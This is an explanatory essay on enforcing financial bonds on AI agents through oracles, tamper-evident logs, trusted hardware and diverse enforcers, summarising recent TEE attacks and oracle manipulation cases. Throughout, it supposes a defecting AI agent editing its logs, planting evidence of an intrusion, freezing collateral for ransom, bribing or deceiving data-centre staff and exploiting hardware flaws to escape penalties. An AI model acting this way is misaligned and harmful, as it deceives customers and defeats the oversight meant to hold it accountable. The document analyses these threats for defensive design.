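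Prices matter to a bond because its collateral may be a token whose value changes. Typically, several computers fetch the price independently and a program combines their answers. Allen and colleagues explain that this guarantees a faithful report as long as fewer than some fraction of the computers, such as a third, are dishonest. An attacker who can move the market can change the reported price without corrupting any of the computers.

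Some contracts read prices from an automated exchange, a contract that holds a pool of dollars and tokens and sets the price by their ratio. To multiply the price by r in the commonest design, a trader has to add

$$D(\sqrt{r} - 1)$$

dollars, where D is the number of dollars already in the pool. Doubling the price in a pool with $1 million on each side takes about $414,000. If the attacker can trade back before anyone else reacts, it recovers almost all of this and pays only fees, about $2,500 at 0.3% per trade. A contract that reads the price at that moment would value the tokens at twice what they are worth.

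Averaging the price over an hour makes the attack far more expensive. Other traders will sell tokens into the pool until the price returns to normal, leaving the attacker with tokens worth $293,000 that cost it $414,000. If it had to repeat this in every 12-second slot for an hour, it would lose about $36 million. But an average is slow to reflect a real fall in price, so a bond could lose most of its value before the escrow required the agent to add more.

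In October 2022 a trader made about $110 million from the lending platform Mango Markets. He pushed up the price of a token on the exchanges that Mango used as a reference, the oracles accurately reported the inflated price, and he then borrowed against his holdings.

The KelpDAO theft exposed another weakness in valuing collateral. The thieves deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH on Aave and borrowed other assets against it. According to OAK Research, Aave's contracts and price oracle worked as designed throughout. Afterwards, at most 26% of the rsETH on other blockchains still had an original token behind it. An agent whose bond consisted of rsETH on those blockchains would have had much less to lose, even though it had done nothing wrong.

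### Proving what a website said

Most facts about an agent's work are on ordinary websites and company systems. Web encryption protects the connection but doesn't give the visitor a signed copy of the page that would convince someone else. The visitor and the website share one secret key, so the visitor could have written the page and encrypted it with that key. If a customer's website confirms delivery, an agent can't prove this to others just by presenting the data it received.

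Allen and colleagues describe three ways around this. The first runs the oracle in protected hardware. In the second, the agent and the oracle jointly set up the connection to the website, and each holds only part of the key until the agent has committed to the data it received, so neither can forge the page alone. In the third, the agent connects through the oracle, which records the encrypted data as it passes and can later check the agent's claims about it.

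The third method is faster and simpler, but the agent knows the whole key. If it can divert the internet route between the oracle and the website, it can impersonate the website and send a false, correctly encrypted page, which the oracle would record as genuine. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend the jointly held key when the stakes are high, though so far it has been used in practice to confirm fairly simple statements, such as somebody's age or credit.

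All three methods prove only where the data came from, so a capable agent would probably attack the website first. Changing one entry in a poorly defended company database is likely easier than defeating the cryptography.

### Voting on what happened

A contract might require an agent to make a reasonable effort or to report a serious fault promptly. Whether the agent did so is a matter of judgement and cannot be settled by a price feed or web page. UMA, one of the oracle systems that Allen and colleagues list, can put such questions to a vote. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands if nobody disputes it within a set period, often two hours. If a dispute continues, holders of UMA's currency vote, and those on the losing side forfeit a small part of their stake.

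In March 2025 this process settled a bet on Polymarket, a site where people trade on future events. People had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. The bet was settled as yes on 25 March, although the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. Users accused one large holder of casting five million votes through three accounts, about a quarter of the total. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the question, but refused refunds because it didn't consider this a market failure.

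The case shows how a large holder's influence can exceed its share of the votes. Voters lose money for disagreeing with the majority, even when the majority is wrong, so anyone who expects a large holder to vote yes has a reason to do the same. The case doesn't prove that one person bought the result, because a quarter of the votes isn't a majority and some voters may honestly have thought that political statements amounted to an agreement.

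The two-hour dispute period is also short enough for a customer to miss. While the customer was asleep or offline, an agent could propose that it had kept its promise, and there would be no vote unless somebody else disputed the claim.

### What corrupting an oracle costs and what it can win

Buying votes costs an attacker less than their market price, because the attacker still owns them afterwards. Suppose five million votes are worth $6 million and the scandal lowers their price by 10%. The attacker loses $600,000, plus a small penalty if it votes on the losing side. An attacker that already owned the currency for other reasons may not need to buy any.

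In an attack on an oracle, the value within the attacker's reach, L, includes the value held in every contract that accepts the oracle's reports. Suppose corrupting an oracle costs $1 million and always works. An escrow designer with a single $100,000 bond might consider that a comfortable margin. If 10,000 other designers reach the same conclusion, about $1 billion is within the attacker's reach if it can forge all the reports before anybody reacts.

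The oracle's operator may not know how large L is, because anyone can write a contract that relies on public reports. LayerZero admitted after the theft that it "didn't police what our DVN was securing" and so hadn't seen the risk. It put KelpDAO's share at 0.36% of the assets on its system. If that share was the $292 million, the total was about $80 billion, though many of those assets didn't depend on LayerZero's verifier alone.

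Limiting how much one false report can release costs less than raising C, the cost of an attack, because raising C requires better protection for every part of the oracle. The forged message released 99.8% of the tokens in KelpDAO's contract at once. If large withdrawals had taken an hour, the pause 46 minutes later would have stopped the theft. For a bond, a delay between the decision and the payment does little harm as long as the agent can't withdraw the bond in the meantime. The delay protects only against forgery, since an agent that blocks its own penalty takes nothing out of the contract.

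### When the agent can edit the logs

An AI agent that breaks a contract has good reason to edit the log of its actions if doing so would hide the breach. The log is the obvious evidence, but it may be on a machine that the agent runs or can break into.

The KelpDAO investigation shows how much evidence an intruder can remove. The attackers designed their software to delete itself and the local logs when it finished. Investigators recovered two parts of it only because an altered program had crashed and left copies of its memory on disk. They never recovered the part that decided which answers to falsify. LayerZero published its full findings a month after the theft, with help from two leading security companies. A month is far longer than the 27 hours Ethereum allows for slashing evidence or the two hours UMA often allows for disputing an answer.

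A common way to protect a log is to link each entry to the one before it by including a hash, or short fingerprint, of that earlier entry. Changing an old entry breaks every later link, but an agent that controls the whole log can recalculate the links. If the customer receives the latest hash every hour, the agent can't change entries made before the last hash was sent without contradicting a hash the customer already has. An agent that plans to defect can still write a false entry in the first place, because the hashes don't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

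Records that the agent can't reach are better evidence. The strongest sign of forgery in the KelpDAO case was a mismatch between two public blockchains, neither of which the attacker had altered. A customer can get similar evidence by having its own sensors, its bank and its internet provider keep separate records of the same job. The agent would then have to falsify all these records consistently, and some of the people who keep them would lose money if the agent succeeded.

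Signed answers would help too. LayerZero's altered nodes gave different answers to the monitoring tools and the verifier. If the nodes had signed every answer, the contradiction would have proved that something was wrong, much as two conflicting votes do in slashing. As in slashing, though, the proof would have identified the key but not who was responsible, since LayerZero owned the nodes and the attacker controlled them. A bonded agent could exploit that ambiguity by blaming its own actions on an intruder, and could even plant traces of a break-in as evidence. A contract can avoid this dispute by making the agent liable for anything signed with its key, but then an honest agent loses its bond if somebody steals the key.

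How well automated enforcement works depends on whether the customer can tell that a promise was broken. If an agent fails to deliver a payment or a sensor reading, the customer notices and has its own record of what didn't arrive. If the agent promised not to copy the customer's files and does so anyway, the only evidence may be on the agent's own machine. A large bond may then reassure the customer without giving the agent much reason to keep its promise.

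## Hardware roots of trust

Evidence on the agent's own machine would be more credible if part of that machine were beyond the agent's control. A hardware root of trust is a chip component meant to be such a part. Its keys and first code must be trusted without further checks, and they are the basis for verifying the rest of the machine. It makes possible a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to protect a program's data and execution from the machine's owner. A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate, hardened device that stores keys and signs with them without releasing them.

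With such hardware, an escrow program or an oracle could in principle run securely on a server whose owner would profit from tampering. Since 2025, however, researchers have broken the leading server TEEs with equipment costing between $50 and $1,000, and in several cases with software alone.

### How a machine proves what it is running

Suppose the oracle in the sensor escrow runs on a rented AMD server, and the customer wants to be sure that it is the published program. AMD's technology for this, SEV-SNP, protects a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hosting company controls the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, and SEV-SNP's designers assumed that it might be hostile. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain the mechanism, which takes six steps:

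1. During manufacture, AMD puts a secret seed into fuses on the chip. A small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, derives the chip's signing key from that seed.
2. When the server starts, the Secure Processor runs first. Its permanent code checks and loads the next piece of firmware, which loads the rest. The firmware's version number goes into the calculation of the signing key.
3. As the oracle's virtual machine loads, the Secure Processor computes a measurement, which is a hash of the machine's initial contents. Engineers call this kind of start-up measured boot.
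4. The oracle requests a report. The Secure Processor signs one that contains the measurement, the firmware versions and a value that the oracle supplies. If the customer chooses a random number for that value, nobody can pass off an old report as new.
5. The customer obtains AMD's certificate for the signing key and follows the chain of signatures up to AMD's root key.
6. The customer accepts the oracle if the signatures are valid, the random number is right, the firmware is recent enough and the measurement matches the published program.

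A matching measurement shows that the right program started. The program may still contain bugs, and the measurement stays the same if an intruder later takes over the program. If an escrow contract rather than a person checks the report, somebody has to update the contract's list of acceptable firmware versions, and whoever controls that list can approve a broken version.

The attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a genuine server and then sent its encrypted data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this attack. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that the stronger designs fail only if a private key has leaked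 from the hardware. He assumes that such a leak would take physical access, but several attacks from 2026 make that doubtful.

### Possible uses for a bond

A signing device could prevent a double vote rather than leave it to be punished afterward. The device would generate a validator's key internally, record every vote it signs and reject any request that conflicts with the record. This would prevent many of the double votes that occur when an operator accidentally runs the same validator in two places.

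The device needs a memory that its owner can't reset, because restoring an old backup would erase the latest vote from the record. The device must also hold the only copy of the key, since two devices with the same key could sign conflicting votes, each consistent with its own device's record. But without a second copy, a hardware failure destroys the key.

A TEE could also run an escrow program that holds the only key to the collateral and signs a payment only under the agreed conditions. Neither party could take the money early, even if one of them owned the server. But the owner could still switch the server off, and Asad and colleagues stress that SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee availability. If the agent's side runs the server, a defecting agent can freeze the collateral and offer to restart the program in return for a share of the money.

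*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes slashing AI agents' stakes on the basis of hardware-signed records of what they did. It is an unreviewed working paper from the foundation behind the system it describes. The signatures would make it harder for an agent to edit its logs, as long as nobody can copy the signing key. An agent with a stolen key could sign false records that clear it or incriminate a rival.

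In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed building enforcement into AI chips. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would add a "guarantee processor" that monitors the chip's use and checks it against agreed rules. An enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering. The design would be open to inspection, and updates could change the rules. A companion paper on the technical options suggested that developers could have these mechanisms ready by 2027.

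The proposal is mainly about agreements between governments and AI developers, such as limits on training runs. The same hardware might enforce a bond made of computing time, for example by refusing to run a defector's programs for a month. That would hurt an agent that depends on those chips, but an agent that can move to older chips that lack a guarantee processor would lose very little.

On Ethereum, specialized builders choose and order transactions for proposers, and a builder who can read pending trades can profit by trading ahead of them. A TEE can hide the trades until the block is complete. Allen and colleagues report that builders now construct nearly half of Ethereum's blocks with trusted computing. Attestation could also show that a builder's program doesn't leave out oracle reports, although the server's owner could still discard a report before it reached the program.

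### Attacks through the memory slots

Attacks on attestation date back to at least 2018, when the Foreshadow attack used software alone to read memory protected by SGX, Intel's earlier TEE. It exploited the way processors execute instructions early and may later discard them. The researchers extracted keys used to sign attestation reports. Because SGX's privacy features hid which machine had signed a report, one stolen key cast doubt on every report. Intel responded with processor updates and new keys.

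Four attacks from 2025 and 2026 use an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between a memory module and its slot. The data passing through it is encrypted, but Intel and AMD gave up some protections to make encryption practical for the very large memories in servers. Identical data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognize repeated values. The processor also cannot check that the data it reads is the latest version.

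| Attack | Cost of equipment | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | The key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |
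| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Forged attestation and access to protected memory on TDX, with more limited effects on AMD |

The attacker needs both physical access to the server and control of its software. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes. SecurityWeek notes that Battering RAM's interposer worked only on older DDR4 memory, though its inventors expected that a more advanced device could attack DDR5.

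Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, note that earlier work put the cost of a memory interposition setup at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They used it to extract an attestation key from an Intel server whose status was fully up to date, which let them sign reports for programs that ran without any protection.

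The same team used the forged reports against BuilderNet, a service that builds Ethereum blocks inside TEEs. A dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. The team also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, so a customer who pays for protected AI computing might not receive it.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used an interposer that silently discards selected writes to memory, so the processor continues to use old data. On Intel's TDX, which protects virtual machines much as SEV-SNP does, they started their own virtual machine and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's system then issued a valid report for the virtual machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack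 to tamper with DDR5 memory rather than only observe it.

Discarded writes could be a particular problem for a vote-signing program that keeps its record in server memory. If the write that records the latest vote is discarded, the program may sign a conflicting vote, and an honest validator would then face slashing. This scenario is inferred from the attack, and the team did not demonstrate it, but it is a good reason to keep the record in a device with its own protected counter.

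Keysight (2025), which makes test equipment, calls the theft of an attestation key a "Break Once, Run Everywhere" attack, because a verifier can't distinguish a report signed with a stolen key from a genuine one. A forged report lets an attacker offer a rigged oracle to a customer who is choosing one, or join a network that accepts any attested machine, but it doesn't give the attacker control of an escrow already running on someone else's server with its own keys.

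Networks are more exposed when all their machines share one key. Secret, a blockchain for private contracts, gives every validator the same master key, and Chuang and colleagues obtained it by attacking one machine. If 50 machines hold such a key and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that the key leaks is 39%.

### Attacks that need only the host's software

Recent attacks on AMD processors have required control of the host's software or firmware, but no physical access to the server. A TEE is supposed to withstand an attacker with that control.

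| Flaw | Processors | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode signatures (February 2025) | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 4 | Load altered microcode |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Run code inside a protected virtual machine |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD Zen 5, with fixes also issued for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Read and change protected memory, and forge attestation reports |
| BadFuse (May 2026) | AMD EPYC Milan, a Zen 3 server chip | Extract the root seed and forge reports for any firmware version |
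| SKYFALL (2026) | AMD processors | Read data from protected virtual machines, and decrypted microcode |

Microcode is low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD's chips are meant to accept only microcode that AMD has signed, but the signature check relied on an insecure hash. As a result, a malicious host could load its own microcode under SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting customers' virtual machines from the host. The customer's protection therefore depended on code that the host could replace. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of flaws in trusted execution environments dates Google's discovery of this flaw to February 2025.

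An attacker can use StackWarp to recover a common type of private key from a single faulty signature, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). A hosting company, or an intruder in its systems, could obtain an oracle's signing key this way and forge a report. AMD released updates for its main server processors in July and October 2025, before the disclosure, but fixes for some embedded models weren't due until April 2026.

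Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that malicious motherboard firmware could leave part of the processor's memory routing unlocked during start-up. AMD's SEV-SNP protection then reported that it had started correctly even though an essential table was missing. The attack worked every time and required no access to the victim's program.

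*SKYFALL* builds on an earlier family of attacks and exploits gaps in AMD's mitigations for them. An update that blocks one known attack may therefore leave a similar one possible.

Every flaw in the table affects AMD. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* claims that outside researchers have found no comparable flaws in Intel's latest platforms. Intel has an obvious interest in this comparison, which mostly leaves out side channels (leaks through timing and other indirect signs). Foreshadow also shows that software attacks have defeated Intel's designs before. For a bond that has to last a year, a recent period without publicly known flaws is only moderately reassuring.

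### What the manufacturers will fix

Intel and AMD both place interposers outside their threat models, the lists of attacks their products are meant to resist. Intel declined to issue a CVE, the standard label for a security flaw, for WireTap and Battering RAM, and said that those who rely on attestation should "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". Intel repeated that position for DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). On the same grounds, AMD ruled out mitigating a similar attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

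Vendors partly choose which attacks they defend against. In December 2025 AMD released updates against an attack on its Secure Processor that requires physical access, though it still describes the attack as out of scope in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Intel offers an optional integrity mode on newer server processors that helps against Battering RAM but doesn't stop an attacker from using DDRop to forge the measurement of their own virtual machine.

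Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for servers in a guarded data centre. Customers there trust the hosting company not to tamper with the running hardware but do not trust its software, as Asad and colleagues explain. Chuang and colleagues say that many blockchain networks let anyone with an attested machine join from any location. The exclusion is much harder to accept for those networks. If a bonded agent's owner keeps the server, the manufacturers' own statements are reason enough not to rely on it.

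An update can restore trust after a repairable flaw. The manufacturer fixes the firmware or microcode, raises its version number and issues new certificates, and verifiers stop accepting the old version. AMD builds the version into the signing key by hashing the chip's root seed R repeatedly. In simplified form,

$$s_{255} = R, \qquad s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

where H is the hash function. Firmware with security version v receives a key derived from s<sub>v</sub>. Anyone with s<sub>v</sub> can calculate the values for older versions, but would have to reverse the hash to reach newer ones. An attacker who breaks version 10 can therefore forge reports for versions up to 10, and a verifier that insists on version 11 is safe.

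This protection depends on R staying secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from a Milan chip with software alone. They started from a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 and that an attacker can still reach by loading old firmware. With R, they could calculate the key for any version, including those AMD hasn't released.

AMD replied that no action was needed because the attack begins with a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This answer is weak because the repeated hashing exists to protect up-to-date verifiers from flaws in old firmware. AMD can't replace the seed in chips it has sold, so a cautious verifier would stop accepting Milan processors.

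Raising the version number also doesn't help when a key is stolen from an up-to-date machine, as in TEE.fail. Someone has to discover the theft and add that chip to a revocation list. Sakurai warns that reporting a compromise to the manufacturer and waiting for it to act may take time. If an agent uses a stolen key only once, to escape one penalty, perhaps nobody will have a reason to investigate.

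Revocation could even help a defector. If the defector steals and publishes the attestation key of the chip that an honest oracle runs on, verifiers should reject the oracle's reports. The deadline for imposing the penalty may then pass while the oracle's operator looks for another machine.

Fixes can take long enough to matter for a bond with a fixed term. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before the public did. During those months, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited machines that still passed attestation.

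### Can a digital agent reach the hardware?

An AI agent can't insert a circuit board itself, but the interposer attacks still matter to a bond designer if the agent's owner, or a company that the agent controls, can buy the server.

A guarded data centre is a greater obstacle, but an agent can pay or deceive someone who works there. DDRop needs only one brief visit to fit a small board, which takes minutes. The agent supplies the expertise and does everything afterwards in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, contractors and people who handle equipment in transit among those who might have the opportunity. A technician given a forged work order could even install the board in good faith.

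Paying the accomplice would account for nearly all the cost, because the parts are cheap. A $10 million bond deters gains up to $9.5 million if enforcement works 95% of the time. If $100,000 buys a 50% chance of defeating that enforcement, the bond deters gains only up to $4.85 million.

A hired accomplice may take the money and do nothing, blackmail the agent or go to the police. Failed attempts had little consequence for the agents in the Cairn intrusions, but an agent that approached even twenty technicians would probably attract attention. Researchers demonstrated these attacks on equipment they controlled, and no well-known theft has used an interposer. Physical access therefore remains a barrier, especially where cameras record every visit and two people have to be present.

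Software-only attacks avoid that barrier. An agent could gain control of the host by breaking into the hosting company, a task similar to those the strongest models complete in AISI's tests, although nobody responded to alarms in those tests. It might also rent an entire physical server and install its own hypervisor, which would give it control of the host's software without a break-in. The building's guards would then protect the server from everyone else. Exploiting flaws such as Fabricked from a rented server would also require the hosting company to let customers change the motherboard's firmware.

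Agents may become good at finding flaws in hardware roots of trust. Shen and Qin searched AMD's old security bulletins and worked out an exploit from an entry that gave no technical details. Hardware is harder to attack than ordinary software because the firmware is undocumented and experiments can permanently alter the test chips, but an agent with money can buy replacements.

The manufacturers' signing systems are the most valuable target. Asad and colleagues observe that SEV-SNP replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in AMD. An attacker who could sign firmware as AMD, or issue certificates as Intel, could make a rigged escrow look genuine on any number of machines. Even a very expensive attack might be worthwhile, because the attacker could profit from every bond that depends on that manufacturer.

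Manufacturers presumably guard their root keys closely, but an intruder who can submit requests to the systems that routinely certify new chips and firmware can use a signing key without stealing it. In 2023 criminals who had broken into the computer maker MSI published private keys, including some for Intel Boot Guard, a feature that controls which firmware a machine may start. Those keys couldn't sign attestation reports, but the breach shows that an ordinary network intrusion can expose keys that hardware depends on.

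### Sealed cases, known locations and open designs

Interposers exploit the exposed connection between the processor and its memory. A hardware security module (HSM) doesn't expose this connection, because it keeps its processor, memory and keys inside one protected case. The strictest level of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for such devices, requires a case that detects intrusion from any direction and erases the keys in response.

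A hardware security module (HSM) that destroys its key when someone drills into the case protects it very well against theft, but also gives a defector an easy way to block a seizure. The seizure then fails unless enough other key holders remain. An HSM can also sign a false transaction if its authorized user has been deceived.

Protecting an AI chip in the same way is harder, because power, cooling and very fast data connections must pass through the enclosure. The designers of hardware-enabled guarantees need to solve this before a government or company can trust a chip in a rival's building. For a bond, a small HSM that only signs is much more practical.

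A customer who can't put the server in a sealed case may still be able to verify which organization manages it. Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses the unique identifier in each processor for this. An organization signs a certificate for the identifier of every machine it manages, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation matches a certified one. An attestation from a server in the attacker's home would fail this check, even if its signature were valid. The check added about five milliseconds in a prototype.

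| Method | Who confirms the machine's location or owner | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD and a registered cloud provider | Works only on SEV-SNP |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | Works only on SGX and TDX |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organizations, by majority vote | Registration can require witnesses on site |
| TEE Anchor | The organization that manages the machine | The verifier must trust that organization's physical security |

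These methods require trusting the hosting company again, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary. This may be acceptable for a bond, because the customer is mainly worried about the agent, and a large cloud company has little to gain by helping an agent escape a $100,000 penalty. One dishonest employee might still do it. The certificates also don't protect against an agent that rents a server in the approved building and exploits a software flaw.

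Secret designs are also a weakness because outsiders can't easily check them. Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer AMD's firmware because AMD hadn't published how it protects the root seed. OpenTitan, a project that Google and the non-profit company lowRISC announced in 2019, publishes the design of a root-of-trust chip so that anyone can look for mistakes before manufacture, after which nobody can correct the chip's permanent code.

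An attacker can study the same design, and the buyer of an OpenTitan chip can't easily check that the factory followed it. Somebody also has to create and certify each device's keys. OpenTitan can store keys and check a server's firmware when the server starts, but it doesn't encrypt the server's memory. It would have improved the part of the system that BadFuse attacked, but it wouldn't have helped against an interposer.

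### Which tasks need secrecy?

TEEs offer both secrecy and correct execution, but many forfeiture tasks need only one of them.

| Task | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Checking two conflicting votes | Correct execution |
| Applying an escrow's payment rules | Correct execution |
| Reporting the contents of a public web page | Correct execution, and a secret key to sign the report |
| Checking a customer's private records | Correct execution and secrecy |
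| Holding a validator's key or a key share | Secrecy, and for a validator an up-to-date record of its votes |
| Hiding trades until a block is complete | Secrecy for a few seconds |
| Delivering a report before the deadline | Availability, which a TEE can't guarantee |

In a TEE, even correct execution depends on secrecy, because remote attestation relies on a secret signing key. TEE.fail extracted such a key by observing memory without changing it, and could then certify any program as genuine. An oracle that handles only public data can fail in the same way.

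Blockchains and succinct proofs can ensure correct execution without depending on a secret inside a chip. It is therefore safer to put an escrow's payment rules in a smart contract than in a TEE, and to use succinct proofs for calculations too large for the contract. Generating a proof takes far more computation than running the program once, so a TEE may still be the only practical way to check the work of a large AI model.

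Secrets also differ in how long they have to stay secret. Stolen details of hidden trades lose most of their value once the block is public, but a share of the key to a one-year bond has to stay secret all year. In 2026 alone, researchers disclosed at least five new ways to defeat server TEEs. Many threshold schemes let the holders replace their shares without moving the collateral. If they do so every week on freshly updated machines, shares stolen in earlier weeks are useless, so an attacker has to compromise k holders within the same week.

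## Diverse implementations and substrates

Even weekly replacement of key shares gives little protection if one flaw lets an attacker into every holder's machine. This is an example of common-cause failure, in which one flaw or event disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Designers can reduce this risk by using different programs for the same job, or different substrates. A substrate is what an enforcer runs on, such as a processor family, a proof system or a human committee.

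### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

Computer scientists proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any given pair fails together on one input in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

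Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

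Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed on many of the same cases. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of those cases. A second Virginia program shared 325 failures with the same Irvine program. In a vote among these three, at least two would have been wrong on at least 325 cases, so the vote would have done no better than the best of the three alone. This example deliberately combines programs that share many failures. There were 90 pairs with one program from each university in which both programs failed at least once, and 54 of those pairs had no failures in common.

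About half the faults involved two or more programs. In one task, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed this on a poor grasp of geometry rather than on the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming shared several faults with other students.

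The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other problems. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Even if those objections are mostly right, a designer can't simply assume independence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify the assumption when the required failure rate is extremely low. A million random tests without a joint failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that joint failures occur less than about three times in a million.

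### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Two teams that work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Whenever some inputs are harder than others, two programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams that wrote them never communicate. The excess is the variance in failure probability across inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program gets a hard input wrong 10% of the time, and neither gets an easy one wrong. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on one in 10,000, which is 100 times the independent rate of one in a million.

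In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and joint failures are rarer than independence predicts. This is the best theoretical argument for combining different substrates instead of several programs of one kind. A missing equation in a circuit has no obvious connection to a circuit board in a memory slot. But if both enforcers read the same ambiguous contract or rely on the same false sensor log, the covariance is positive again.

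Security research gives some support to choosing parts deliberately. Miguel Garcia, Alysson Bessani and colleagues searched 18 years of records in the US government's vulnerability database for flaws that affected more than one of 11 operating systems. Several combinations of systems shared few flaws. The researchers cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from these records, which list only reported flaws and may not show every system a flaw affects.

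### What a two-of-three vote gains

Suppose an attacker can disable each of three enforcers with probability p, independently, and the system needs two of them. It fails with probability

$$f(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

At p = 0.1 this is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single enforcer. If a fifth of each enforcer's failures come from a cause that disables all three, the total rises to about 3.8%. The shared cause contributes 2%, and separate failures, with a probability of 8% each, contribute another 1.8%.

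Shared causes of failure matter more as individual enforcers become more reliable. If each enforcer has a 1% chance of failing (p = 0.01), the chance that the whole system fails is 0.03% when failures are independent, but about 0.22% when a fifth of them share a cause. More than nine tenths of the remaining risk then comes from the shared cause, so making each enforcer more reliable does little by itself to reduce that risk.

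| Chance of disabling one enforcer | Chance of disabling two of three independent enforcers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78.4% |
| 90% | 97.2% |

Voting improves security only when each enforcer is already fairly secure. At p = 0.5 it gains nothing, and above that it is worse than a single enforcer. In the earlier example, a $10 million bond could deter gains of up to $1.15 million when an attack cost $200,000 and worked nine times in ten. With three such enforcers and a two-of-three vote, that limit falls to $0.47 million if the attack still costs $200,000 in total, or $0.67 million if it costs twice as much.

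Enforcers of unequal strength cause a similar problem. Suppose the attacker has a 1% chance of breaking one enforcer and a 90% chance of breaking each of the other two. A two-of-three vote fails 81% of the time, because the two weak enforcers can outvote the strong one. Giving the strong enforcer a veto would prevent most forgeries, but an attacker could then block a seizure by silencing that enforcer alone.

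### Combining three kinds of proof

Layer-2 networks, which process transactions outside Ethereum and report the results to it, have gone furthest with this idea. A contract on Ethereum holds the users' deposits and releases them according to those reports, so it faces much the same problem as an escrow. In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed that the contract rely on two out of three kinds of proof: a succinct proof (often called a zero-knowledge, or ZK, proof in this context), a signature from a program in a TEE, and an optimistic proof, which assumes that a result is correct unless somebody successfully challenges it within a set period.

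If the succinct proof and the TEE agree, the result becomes final immediately. If only one of them supports it, the result has to wait seven days and survive the optimistic system's challenges.

Buterin derived the combination from three requirements. Results should normally be final immediately, which rules out waiting for the optimistic system every time. The TEE and the security council, a committee of people, must not be able to approve a result by themselves. Two succinct proofs should not be enough either, because such systems still had many bugs and shared code. An attacker might find a flaw in that shared code, or find one in the first system and keep it secret until finding another in the second.

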